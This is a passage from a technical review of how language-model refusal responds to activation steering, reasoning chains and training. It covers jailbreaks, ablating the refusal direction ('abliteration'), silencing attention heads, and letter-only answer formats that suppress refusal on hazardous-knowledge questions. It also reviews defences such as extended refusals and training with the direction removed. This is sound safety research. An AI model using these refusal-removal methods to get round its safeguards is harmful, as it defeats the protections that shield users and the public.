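Almost all of these curves are averages over many prompts, and an average can have a shape that no individual prompt has. If ten prompts each flip from answer to refusal at a different strength, the first at 1, the second at 2 and so on up to 10, the average refusal rate rises by 10 percentage points per step. Ten prompts that each became 10 points more likely to be refused at every step would give the same average. If the flipping points follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the average is exactly the S-curve in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. The formula can therefore fit the averages perfectly even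 if every prompt flips abruptly.

They fitted their curves to averages because they wanted to describe how the model behaves across many contexts, and they note that the formula fits the averages better than it fits the raw data. The curves therefore can't show whether the model's behaviour on any one prompt changes gradually.

Averaging can also make the log-odds formula seem to fail when every prompt follows it. In the Tülu results, refusal went from 16% to 50% to 98%, which in log-odds is −1.7, 0 and 3.9. The second step is more than twice the first, so the average doesn't fit the formula. But the averages would be almost the same, at 16%, 49% and 98%, if 15 of the 100 prompts were certain to be refused from the start and the log-odds for each of the other 85 rose in a straight line from −4.4 to −0.4 to 3.7.

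Psychologists ran into this problem long before language models existed. Averaging the learning curves of many animals produces a slow, smooth curve, even though many of the animals learn quite abruptly. *Slow or sudden*, a review of such research, traces complaints about group averages back to the 1930s. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites the psychologist William Estes's warning that an infinite variety of individual curves can produce the same mean curve, and applies it to people who discover a rule suddenly but at different times. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 curves from people practising cognitive tasks. Several power laws joined end to end described the individual curves significantly better than the single smooth power law that appears in averages.

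*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studies a closely related case, in which a language model gets many independent attempts at a problem. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails all k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. In the paper's data on mathematics problems, the failure rate fell exponentially for individual problems, but the average over all problems followed a power law.

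The reason is that problems differ in difficulty. If values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure after k attempts is

average of (1 − p)^k = 1/(k + 1)

This average is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. For a single problem with p = 0.5, the figure would be 0.2% after 9 attempts. The average falls slowly because a few very hard problems dominate it. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the exponent of the averaged curve depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that if success rates are spread differently across prompts, the averaged curve is not a clean power law, because its exponent changes gradually with more attempts.

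This shows that a power law in an average is weak evidence about any individual request. The many-shot power law could still be more than an artefact of averaging, because repeated attempts differ from examples in a prompt.

Thresholds seem to differ between inputs. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. It gives a simple proof that when each example has its own threshold, a steering strength that is enough for the most resistant example overshoots the others, and their text loses coherence first. In ordinary models, Finlayson and colleagues steered between languages by moving each token's activation to the middle of the neighbouring basin instead of moving every activation the same distance. This worked better than the best fixed strength, especially on unfamiliar text. Some tokens,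 mostly word fragments, did not change language at any strength.

Neither experiment involved refusal. For refusal, the remedy is to plot a separate curve for each request, with enough replies at each strength to estimate the probability of refusal. Researchers could then align the curves at their crossovers before averaging, so that differences in threshold don't make the average curve look more gradual. They would have to locate the crossovers using a separate set of replies, because aligning noisy curves at the first refusal would create a jump even where there was none.

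### Why a steep curve is not yet a switch

If someone did all this and found that a single request went from answered to refused over a tiny range of strengths, the log-odds formula could still account for it. With steering alone, the probability rises from 10% to 90% over a range of 4.4/a, which is 4.4 units if a is 1 and 0.22 if a is 20. Nothing else about the model has to change. A larger a gives a sharper threshold on a graded quantity, whereas a switch in the strict sense has two stable states and does not easily stay between them.

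One way to look for two internal states is to test for bimodality, which means that measurements pile up at two values with few in the middle. Replies are a poor place to look, because a graded quantity can produce the same pattern. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, the model refused harmful prompts 83% of the time on average, and 68% of the prompts got the same type of reply every time. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are spread evenly across prompts from −3 to 15, a range chosen here to match the 83% average. About 65% of prompts would then give 20 identical decisions. The comparison is rough because Larsen used three-way labels and varying levels of randomness, but it shows that a large stable majority can occur without two internal states.

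Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, also makes a graded quantity look more like a switch. When a model chooses between two opening words, the temperature divides the log-odds, so log-odds of 2 in favour of refusal mean an 88% chance of refusal at a temperature of 1 but 99.9% at 0.3. At 0 the model always picks the more likely word. In Larsen's tests of Llama, the share of prompts that got different labels across five runs rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 12.7% at 0.3, 17.2% at 0.7 and 23.6% at 1.

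Those label changes are some evidence against a switch that flips before the reply begins. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the network performs the same calculation on the same prompt every time until it picks the first word, so a decision made by then should be the same in every run. For the unstable prompts, the network seems to compute a probability of refusing instead of making a decision. However, noise in the judge model accounts for some of the changes, and a switch could still flip later in the reply.

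Scores can also be bimodal because a small difference in the first few words of a reply could grow as the model continues its own text. This may explain a result in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), in which researchers pushed models off topic and had a judge score the replies. They looked for the steering strength that gave an average score of 30 out of 100, but most replies were either on topic or completely derailed, so few scored near 30.

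A better test would reword one request in many small steps from harmless to harmful and measure the activations' projection on the refusal direction several layers after the push. If the projections cluster around two values even though the wording changes evenly, the layers in between are pulling activations into separate states. If the projections stay evenly spread while the replies split into refusals and answers, the projection is graded and the threshold comes later.

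The other test is for hysteresis, which means that a system's state depends on its past as well as on current conditions. A household thermostat might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21, so at 19.5 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) analyses an example from the training of mixture-of-experts models, where a router can come to favour one of two experts. When this bias reinforces itself strongly enough, a bias towards either expert is stable. As outside pressure changes slowly, the router keeps favouring the same expert until that state disappears, then jumps to favouring the other. When the pressure reverses, the router jumps back at a different pressure value.

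If refusal worked like this, the model might start refusing when the push rises to a strength of 4, but not stop until it falls back to 2. At a strength of 3, the model would answer if the push had risen from below 2 and refuse if it had fallen from above 4. An ordinary S-curve, even a steep one, gives the same probability of refusal at 3 in both cases.

Running a model separately at each strength can't detect hysteresis, because each run starts with no memory of the last. Within a conversation, the text so far and the activations stored for earlier tokens act as a kind of memory. The text alone can have a large effect. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that a model's answer to an identical request often depended on the previous turn, and that the same kind of earlier turn raised compliance in some model families and lowered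 it in others. But the earlier turn was still in the prompt, so the network was responding to a different input.

A test for a true switch would therefore have to change the push partway through a reply while holding the text fixed. Researchers could use a push to make a model begin refusing a harmless request, remove the push, and record the log-odds of continuing to refuse. They could then give an unsteered copy the same request and the same opening words. If the two copies have the same log-odds, the words are sustaining the refusal. If the first copy's log-odds are higher, its stored activations are sustaining the refusal too, and varying the strength of the original push would show whether their effect fades gradually or persists until it suddenly disappears.

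## Refusal over the course of reasoning and answering

A language model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already picked, so an early choice can settle the rest of a reply. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of opening with an apology. It refuses 98% of the time after an apology and 10% of the time after any other opening. Before the first word, the chance of refusal is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 72%, which is 0.9 in log-odds. After the first word, the log-odds are 3.9 if the model opened with an apology and −2.2 if it didn't.

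This can happen without a sudden switch inside the network. The network computed a middling probability, the random choice of a word turned that into a definite opening, and the rest of the text followed from it. A sudden change in what a model is about to do can come from the text, the activations, or both.

### The first few tokens of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave the standard account of how refusal depends on a reply's first few tokens. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, and over 96% of each model's replies began with the same one or two stock phrases. When they started the two base models' replies with refusal phrases, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% in Llama 2, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% in Gemma.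 The base models had no safety training, so an ordinary tendency to continue text was enough to sustain a refusal once it had begun. The same tendency undermined refusal in the chat models, where the chance of further harmful text rose from near zero to over 50% once a reply already contained the first few tokens of a harmful answer.

To find what safety training had changed, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model at every token of a harmful answer. They used the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities, p, is from another, q:

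KL = sum over possible next tokens of p × ln(p/q)

If the chat model gives an apology a probability of 95% and the base model gives it 5%, with all other outcomes grouped together, the divergence is about 2.65. If the two probabilities are 60% and 55%, it is 0.005. In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The researchers suggest that training had little chance to change the later tokens. People rarely write example replies that begin harmfully and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning for reinforcement learning to penalise.

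Later work qualifies this picture. The shallowness depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly models suppress unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100, and found that training in stages raised the average score across three models from 3.3 to 9.0. A model's activations may also still distinguish harmful from harmless content while it continues a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) placed the markers that normally open the assistant's turn in the middle of answers. Activations at those markers separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation was clearer further into the answer. Activations at the answer's own words gave a much weaker signal.

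A medical model showed a similar gap between detecting harm and refusing. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found that signs of concern appeared while the model was still reading the request in 11 of 14 cases that it refused, and in none of 20 harmless cases. These signs also appeared for six harmful requests that the model answered. Signs of explicit refusal mostly appeared only as the answer began. The timing is approximate because there were so few requests, but it fits the earlier evidence that harm and refusal are separate signals.

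The opening of a response can affect whether a model refuses, even without safety training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a single opening token could make the base version of OLMo-3 7B refuse a harmless request or stop it from refusing a harmful one. The base model had evidently learned both kinds of continuation, and the opening token determined which one it produced.

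### What carries the decision at the start of an answer

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* looked for the part of the network that decides between refusing and answering. Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 41 of the study's 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. The study computed difference-in-means directions at every layer for each of the first four tokens of the reply. Given one refused and one answered request, the best direction ranked them correctly 73% of the time, compared with about 85% for the full linear probe. The decision was therefore partly readable from a single direction, though with 70 requests the full probe's advantage could be anywhere from 5 to 33 percentage points.

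Disabling any one of the model's 336 attention heads left its refusals intact, and so did disabling a whole attention layer in the middle of the network. Heavier damage stopped the refusals only by reducing the output to gibberish. In SmolLM2 1.7B, unlike in the other models, a single direction predicted whether the model would refuse as well as the full probe did. SmolLM2 refused only 63% of plainly harmful requests to begin with, and the study's speculative explanation is that weakly enforced refusal may need less machinery.

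The study also tested when the decision could still change. It took replies that a jailbreak had turned towards compliance and added the harm direction back over different stretches of text.

| Where the harm direction was added | Refusals restored |
|---|---|
| Whole reply | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Opening token only | 9% |
| Whole reply, at half strength | 0% |

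The important stretch is longer than one token but finishes well before the end. Because the model always wrote its most probable next token, the apparent threshold in the last row can hide a smaller rise in the chance of refusal.

### Resampling the reasoning sentence by sentence

In reasoning models, the chain of thought gives word choice many more chances to determine whether the model refuses. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the point where refusal or compliance is determined in four open models. Three learned to reason by distillation, which means training on text that a larger model wrote. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, went through reinforcement learning and learned to reason explicitly about safety rules.

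For each of about 2,400 harmful or borderline requests, each model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full and specific help). If the reasoning made no difference, answers from the same chain would vary about as much as answers from different chains. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores.

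| Model | Same request | Same request and same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages exaggerate the effect of the reasoning. Suppose 24 of the 25 answers to a request are refusals and one complies. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is about 0.20. Within chains, it is 0.4 for the chain with the compliant answer and 0 for the other four, an average of 0.08. This average is less than half the overall standard deviation, even though one compliant answer is no evidence that the reasoning matters.

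Individual requests give much stronger evidence. For one request, the distilled Llama model produced five reasoning chains, and the ten answers from each chain all agreed. The average scores for the five chains were 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. This pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance, so the reasoning determined the outcome for this request.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 requests of this kind for each of two models. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model write the rest ten times, and recorded how much the outcomes varied. In the distilled Llama model, the variation dropped sharply near the beginning, often after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS, it shrank gradually over the whole chain. This gradual decline doesn't seem to be an effect of averaging, because the individual GPT-OSS chains they plotted also changed gradually.

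In a separate test of the first sentence, the distilled model continued 15 times from each of several openings. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. A second model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 responded to the same openings in broadly the same way, so both may have learned the association from DeepSeek-R1's writing.

Other openings led to intermediate average scores, which are the most useful for telling a switch from a graded quantity. The scores for one opening had an average of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what a mixture of zeros and ones with that average would give (√(0.32 × 0.68) ≈ 0.47). The opening had set an intermediate probability of compliance, but nearly every answer was either a complete refusal or full help.

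The researchers chose requests for which the reasoning mattered, so these results don't show how common such cases are. The two models differ in both size and training, and either difference could explain why one settles early and the other late.

### How often reasoning changes the outcome

For most requests, reasoning seldom seems to change whether a model refuses. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B and three other reasoning models with thousands of harmful and harmless requests. They trained a probe on the activation at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. When they compared a request the model went on to refuse with one it went on to answer, the probe ranked the two correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The first word of the reasoning predicted little on its own. Within the prompt,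 the signal was weak until the last few tokens, where it rose sharply.

The researchers also kept the first 20%, 40% or more of each reasoning chain and had the model answer eight times from that point. They measured disagreement among the eight answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that were refusals. This value is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Its average was already below 0.2 after 20% of the reasoning, and a split of 95% to 5% would give 0.19.

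Chains of thought nevertheless often read like deliberation. Between 15% and 34% of them changed stance at least once, for example from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards help. Most of these changes (71% to 92%, depending on the model) had no significant effect on the chance of refusal. About three quarters occurred when that chance was already at most 5% or at least 95%. The changes that did have an effect usually moved the outcome towards the new stance.

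This does not necessarily conflict with the sentence-by-sentence results. Ri and colleagues averaged over large test sets with many clear cases, and a probe can score well by recognising those. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied close calls. Even in their full set, GPT-OSS's answers to the same request varied very little before the team fixed the reasoning.

A settled outcome is also weak evidence for a discrete switch, because a graded quantity far from its threshold would look just as fixed. Enough pressure can still change the outcome, as when Reblitz-Richardson used opposing arguments to reverse refusals in GPT-OSS.

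### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to estimate the probability of refusal from the last layer's activation and applied it to each token of the reasoning. In several models that often gave harmful answers, including distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, the estimated probability of refusing harmful requests rose, levelled off, and then dropped abruptly at the fixed markers that close the reasoning, just before the answer. Models that refused more reliably, such as Phi-4 and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop, so the markers alone do not cause it.

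Yin and colleagues conclude that the unsafe models intend to refuse throughout their reasoning and that something suppresses the intention at the end. That conclusion depends on what the probe measures. It was trained on harmful requests that the model had refused and harmless requests that it had answered, so it may detect harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. It was also trained only on the final token, after the closing markers, so a high score in the middle of the reasoning may mean only that the text is about something harmful.

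In that case the model registers harm all along, but its decision about what to do becomes readable only at the markers. Zhao and colleagues found the same division between the end of a request and the markers that follow it. In the models Ri and colleagues studied, the activations of chains that ended in refusal and chains that ended in compliance were far apart at the first token, closer together in the middle, and far apart again at the end. This also suggests that the middle of the reasoning is a poor place to read the decision.

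The drop could also look abrupt partly because the score is a probability. If the underlying log-odds fell in equal steps from 8 to 6, 4, 2, 0 and −2, the score would go from 99.97% to 99.8%, 98%, 88%, 50% and 12%, staying nearly flat at first and then falling sharply. Plotting the log-odds would show whether they actually fall this evenly.

A probe's score cannot cause compliance, so the researchers also intervened in the network. They estimated how much each attention head raised or lowered the score at the drop, then silenced the heads that lowered it most. Silencing the top 3% cut harmful answers to below 10%. Before that, two of the distilled models had given harmful answers to between 19% and 38% of requests, depending on the test set. Those heads evidently contribute to compliance, but it is less clear whether they do so through the drop, because a head affects much more than one score.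 The test also counted only harmful answers, so a model that refused everything would have passed it.

Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common. Something in the reasoning text therefore contributes to the drop and makes refusals less common, but it is unclear how much refusal depends on the text and how much on the activations.

### Two carriers of refusal

Yang and colleagues separated the two in *Beyond a Single Direction*. They took 100 harmful requests that the distilled Llama model always refused, steered the model away from refusal, and varied its chain of thought. In some runs they kept the original reasoning, in others they removed it, and in others they had the steered model write new reasoning. Finally, they gave this new reasoning to the model without steering.

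| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Direction from the end of the request | Original | 39% |
| Direction from the end of the reasoning | Original | 43% |
| Direction from the end of the request | Removed | 70% |
| Direction from the end of the request | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| None | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

Steering the activations but keeping the original reasoning left most refusals in place. Rewriting the reasoning without steering left about half, presumably because the unsteered activations still made refusal more likely. Doing both ended nearly all of them. Refusal therefore depends on both the activations and the text of the reasoning, because changing both ended more refusals than changing either alone. The two are not independent, since each new word depends on the activations and the network computes later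 activations from the words.

The result resembles the earlier toy model, in which refusal depends on a total. Suppose the log-odds of compliance start at −3.3, steering adds 2.8, and the rewritten reasoning adds 3.2. The predicted compliance rates are then about 38% with steering alone, 48% with the reasoning alone, and 94% with both. Three numbers can always be chosen to match three rates, as these were, so only the fourth rate, with neither change, tests the toy model. The predicted rate is 4%, and the observed rate was 0% among requests picked because the language model refused them. Two graded effects that add together can therefore account for the pattern without a switch.

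The last row of the table is also a partial test for a latched decision. When the researchers removed the steering, about half of the new behaviour remained. But the unsteered model recomputed its activations from the rewritten text, so the effect persisted through the text rather than through a latch inside the network.

The researchers did not report how often the model answers with neither steering nor reasoning, so some of the rise from 39% to 70% could come from removing the reasoning rather than from steering becoming more effective. Each rate is also based on only 100 requests to a single model, so differences as small as that between 39% and 48% are uncertain. The researchers noticed that the original chains of reasoning dwelt on ethics and the rewritten ones left it out, but they did not test whether removing those passages, or any other part of the reasoning, would change the answers.

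### The first token of the reasoning

The refusal cliff comes at the end of the reasoning, but Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a drop in the refusal signal at the beginning, in models from the same DeepSeek family. They compared three distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same base families. While the models read a harmful request, the two groups had partly similar projections on a set of refusal directions. At the first token they wrote, the projection stayed high in the chat models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models.

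The drop is the change in the gap between the two models' projections from just before the reply began to just after, divided by the average size of the four projections. For example, if the chat model stays at 4 while the reasoning model falls from 3 to 1, the gap grows from 1 to 3 and the average size is 3, so the drop is 2/3, or 67%. The measured drops were 189% for the Llama pair, 20% for the smaller Qwen pair and 100% for the larger one.

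The two kinds of model are hard to compare at the first token because a chat model's first token begins its answer, often a refusal, while a reasoning model's begins its thinking. The reasoning models nearly always started with a word like "Okay", even when they later refused, so neither that word nor a drop that comes with it can determine whether the model refuses. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* shows how much such a measurement depends on the opening words. The projection on a harm direction at the start of a reply was 2.80 normally and 0.22 under the jailbreak, but an unrelated, harmless opening lowered it further, to −0.82.

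The interventions in *First Token Matters* are more convincing. Replacing the first token of the reasoning with a safety-related word reduced harmful answers from 49.2% to 20.1% in the distilled Qwen 7B model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the distilled Llama. Adding the refusal direction at that token had a similar effect, reducing harmful answers to 15.0% and 7.4%. The start of the reasoning has a large effect on the outcome, which fits the sentence-level results for the same Llama model.

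The two studies found that refusal collapses at opposite ends of the reasoning, partly because they measured different things. One used a last-layer probe trained at the end of the reasoning, and the other averaged projections over all layers, with directions taken from a different model. Both drops also occur where one kind of text ends and another begins, so a sudden change there may reflect the change of text as much as a change of decision.

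### Across layers, and in a forced choice

All of these measurements track refusal from one token to the next. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tracked it from layer to layer within a single token. They gave models a test of hazardous knowledge in its usual four-option multiple-choice format and in an open-ended version. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B refused a fair number of the open-ended questions, Llama more than Qwen, and almost none of the multiple-choice ones. The models chose the correct letter about as often for questions they had refused in open-ended form as for the rest.

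The researchers used a tuned lens, a small trained module that estimates from a middle layer's activation which token the network will output. For open-ended questions in Llama, the probability of the token that usually opens a refusal rose slowly from layer 11 to layer 25. For multiple-choice questions, the refusal token's probability stayed near zero, while that of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18. In Qwen, the refusal token's probability rose between layers 16 and 35, and the correct letter's between layers 22 and 25.

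The drop in refusals came from the instruction to reply with only a letter, not from the list of options. On questions that Llama usually refused, this instruction lowered the probability of a refusal opening from about 50% to 5%. At layer 11, activations for open-ended versions of these questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. For multiple-choice versions, the similarity was 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts.

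Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 77% to about 65%, and the probability of opening with a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random heads from the same layers had little effect. The two do compete in Llama, but these heads account for only a small part of the lost refusals, and refusal did not return in Qwen.

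The slow climb is evidence against a switch that flips at the same layer in every prompt. It is weaker evidence about any single prompt, because the curves are averages. The letter's sharp rise shows only that the network settles on a letter within a few layers, since the log-odds behind it may have risen steadily. A gradual build-up across layers also doesn't mean that the decision forms gradually as the model writes, since the network goes through all its layers before it produces the first word.

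## How training shapes the refusal region

Developers mostly teach refusal with example replies that tend to open alike. Qi and colleagues found that the trained models then repeat a few stock phrases. This repetition may help explain why removing a single direction stops so many refusals. If so, developers could make refusal more robust by changing the examples, or by training the model to refuse even while its activations are disrupted.

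### Why refusals might share a direction

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the shared direction to the first token of the example refusals. The study uses OLMo-2 1B, a small open chat model. The network scores each possible next token by comparing the last layer's activation with a list of numbers that belongs to that token, called its output vector. When the model trains on the first token of a reply, the gradient at the last layer is

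g = −w + (average output vector, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities)

where w is the output vector of the token in the example. Training moves the activation against the gradient and therefore towards w. If every example refusal begins with "I", every step pushes towards the same w, whether the request was about fraud or explosives. If the refusals begin with different words, the steps point in more directions.

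Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank. For a set of arrows,

stable rank = (total squared length) / (largest share of that total along any one direction)

Four arrows of length 1 have a total of 4. If all four point east, one direction accounts for the whole total, and the stable rank is 4/4 = 1. If two point east and two point north, no direction accounts for more than 2, and the stable rank is 4/2 = 2. For the opening words themselves, the stable rank is the number of examples divided by the count of the most common opening. It is 1 for 80 refusals that all start with "I", and 2 if 40 start with "I", 20 with "Sorry" and 20 with "This".

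Labunets took one small training step at a time on sets of 60 harmful requests and recorded how the activations moved. On average, they moved along the refusal direction when the target was a refusal, and the opposite way when it was a compliant reply or random English words. The movements had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, close to those of the model's activations for harmful requests after subtracting the harmless average.

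This is weaker evidence about the direction's origin than it seems, because the model had already learned to refuse. A model that refuses through one direction would probably respond to another refusal example by moving along that direction, wherever it came from. In the released checkpoints of OLMo-2, a working refusal direction existed after supervised training, but ablating it removed far fewer refusals at that stage than after later stages. The stable ranks at those stages were similar, so something other than a change in stable rank must have made refusal easier to remove.

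A training experiment gives better evidence. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions and trained separate copies of the model to refuse them, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Labunets stopped training each copy when it first refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more openings had higher stable ranks, and ablating one direction removed fewer of their refusals. Labunets deliberately varied only the wording of the refusals, but the copies needed different amounts of training to reach 60%.

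The experiment is small, and Labunets found each direction on the same questions used to test it. The experiment also covers only the removal of a single direction, and a stable rank of 3 might mean that someone has to remove three. Labunets doubts that varied openings alone would be a complete defence. Like the participation ratio, stable rank can't distinguish a switch from a graded quantity.

### Which weights carry refusal

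Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for the weights that safety training had changed in ways that matter for refusal. They copied parts of a safety-trained model into a counterpart that had the same design but lacked that training. Their largest test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, all of which the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. Copying the whole model would therefore transfer all 100 refusals in each set.

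| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention parts | 8 | 2 |
| All feedforward parts | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

Feedforward weights transfer much more refusal than attention weights. In a second pair of models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, transferring feedforward weights also led to more refusals on a set of 30 prompts (21, compared with 5 for attention weights). This fits the guess by Marbut and colleagues that feedforward parts store most trained refusal. However, feedforward parts contain several times as many weights as attention parts, so we might expect them to carry more of anything the model learned.

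The two kinds of transplant together account for refusals of at most 69 of the 100 harmful prompts, so at least 31 were not refused with either one. Refusal of those prompts must depend on both kinds of weights together, or on weights that neither transplant included.

Zong and colleagues also copied feedforward weights four layers at a time. Layers 8 to 11 transferred the most refusals, 13 of the 100, but layers 20 to 23 transferred 11. A middle block ranked first in all six of their searches for the most useful block, though some of those searches rested on one or two refusals out of 30. "Concentrated in the middle" is therefore a bit strong. Adding blocks in the best order raised the count from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, and the last block lowered it to 61. That drop could be noise, but similar drops appeared in several smaller tests, including one from 24 to 19 out of 30.

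The weights that brought back the most refusal of harmful prompts also brought back the most over-refusal of harmless ones, so a developer could not separate the two by choosing between attention and feedforward weights.

### Longer refusals

If short, uniform refusals make the refusal direction easy to remove, longer ones might make it harder. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*. ("Abliteration" is a common name for permanently removing the refusal direction from the weights.) They trained three models on extended refusals, which give a neutral overview of the topic, then decline, then explain why the request is unethical. The training data contained 4,289 harmful prompts with such refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers.

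They computed a new direction for each model after this training. Otherwise, a defence could succeed just by moving the old direction. They used the candidate direction whose removal reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. The table gives refusal rates on 550 harmful questions.

| Model | Original | Original, direction removed | Extended refusals | Extended refusals, direction removed |
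|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 96.7% |

The training lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points and made the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Removing the refusal direction afterwards harmed performance more than removing it from the original models did. In the smallest Qwen model, it lowered the MMLU score from 59.6% to 54.4%. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which is a serious gap because their method trains a model on thousands of refusals.

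The scoring may also overstate how well the method works. A judge model rated whether each reply was safe, and these models had learned to begin with a harmless overview. A reply that gave the overview but never refused could still be rated safe.

There is also no comparison with equally long training on short refusals, though another study partly fills this gap. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B extra training on ordinary refusals. After ablation, it still answered 73.3% of harmful requests, down from 90.4%. More refusal training alone evidently helps a little, but far too little to explain a refusal rate above 90%.

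It is less clear why extended refusals work. Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that training on them keeps the model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts apart even after ablation. Their measurements for Llama 2 don't support this. After ablation, the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts were 83.3 units apart in the original model and 61.0 in the trained one, yet the trained model refused over four times as often. Labunets's account may explain the effect better. Extended refusals have more varied openings as well as more content, because an overview of email spoofing starts with different words from an overview of shoplifting. Nobody has separated the effects of content and varied openings by training one model on long refusals with a fixed opening and another on short refusals with varied ones.

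### Training with the direction removed

Yu and colleagues take a more direct approach by training the model to refuse without the refusal direction. During training, they remove the direction from the model's activations on some harmful requests. They recompute the direction every four steps because training keeps changing the network. After training, the model runs normally.

Xie and colleagues instead chose one direction beforehand and removed it at random layers and tokens. They also trained the model on replies that start to comply and then refuse. The table shows how often models gave harmful answers after ablation.

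| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Training with the direction removed | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% | Yu and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% | Yu and colleagues |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 83.5% | 0.2% | Xie and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 73.3% | 36.9% | Xie and colleagues |
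| Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% | Xie and colleagues |

The two studies used different test prompts and different versions of ablation, so their figures are not directly comparable. Within each study, ordinary refusal training mostly had a much smaller effect than training with the direction removed. This is good evidence that a network can learn other ways to refuse when the direction is unavailable during training.

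The side effects differ between the methods. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, Llama 3's MMLU score fell from 65.9% to 65.2%, and the share of harmless prompts with alarming wording that it answered rose from 97.2% to 97.6%. The training had included 150 prompts from the same collection, which probably helped. Llama 3's performance fell more under the method of Xie and colleagues. Its score for conversation quality dropped from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems dropped from 75.4% to 72.4%. It wrongly refused 29% of a test set designed to provoke over-refusal, compared with 39.5% after ordinary refusal training, but there is no figure for the original model.

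Xie and colleagues also varied how often they removed the direction during training. They used the same probability to select layers and, separately, tokens, so a probability of 0.5 meant removing the direction at about a quarter of all combinations of layer and token (0.5 × 0.5).

| Share of places where training removed the direction | Harmful answers after ablation | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
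| 0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 1% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 9% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 25% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 49% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Protection appears almost all at once, somewhere between 9% and 25%, while over-refusal rises throughout. Occasional removal may leave enough copies of the direction elsewhere for the network to keep relying on it, while frequent removal does not. Each row describes a separately trained model rather than one model under increasing pressure, so the jump does not show that refusal is a switch.

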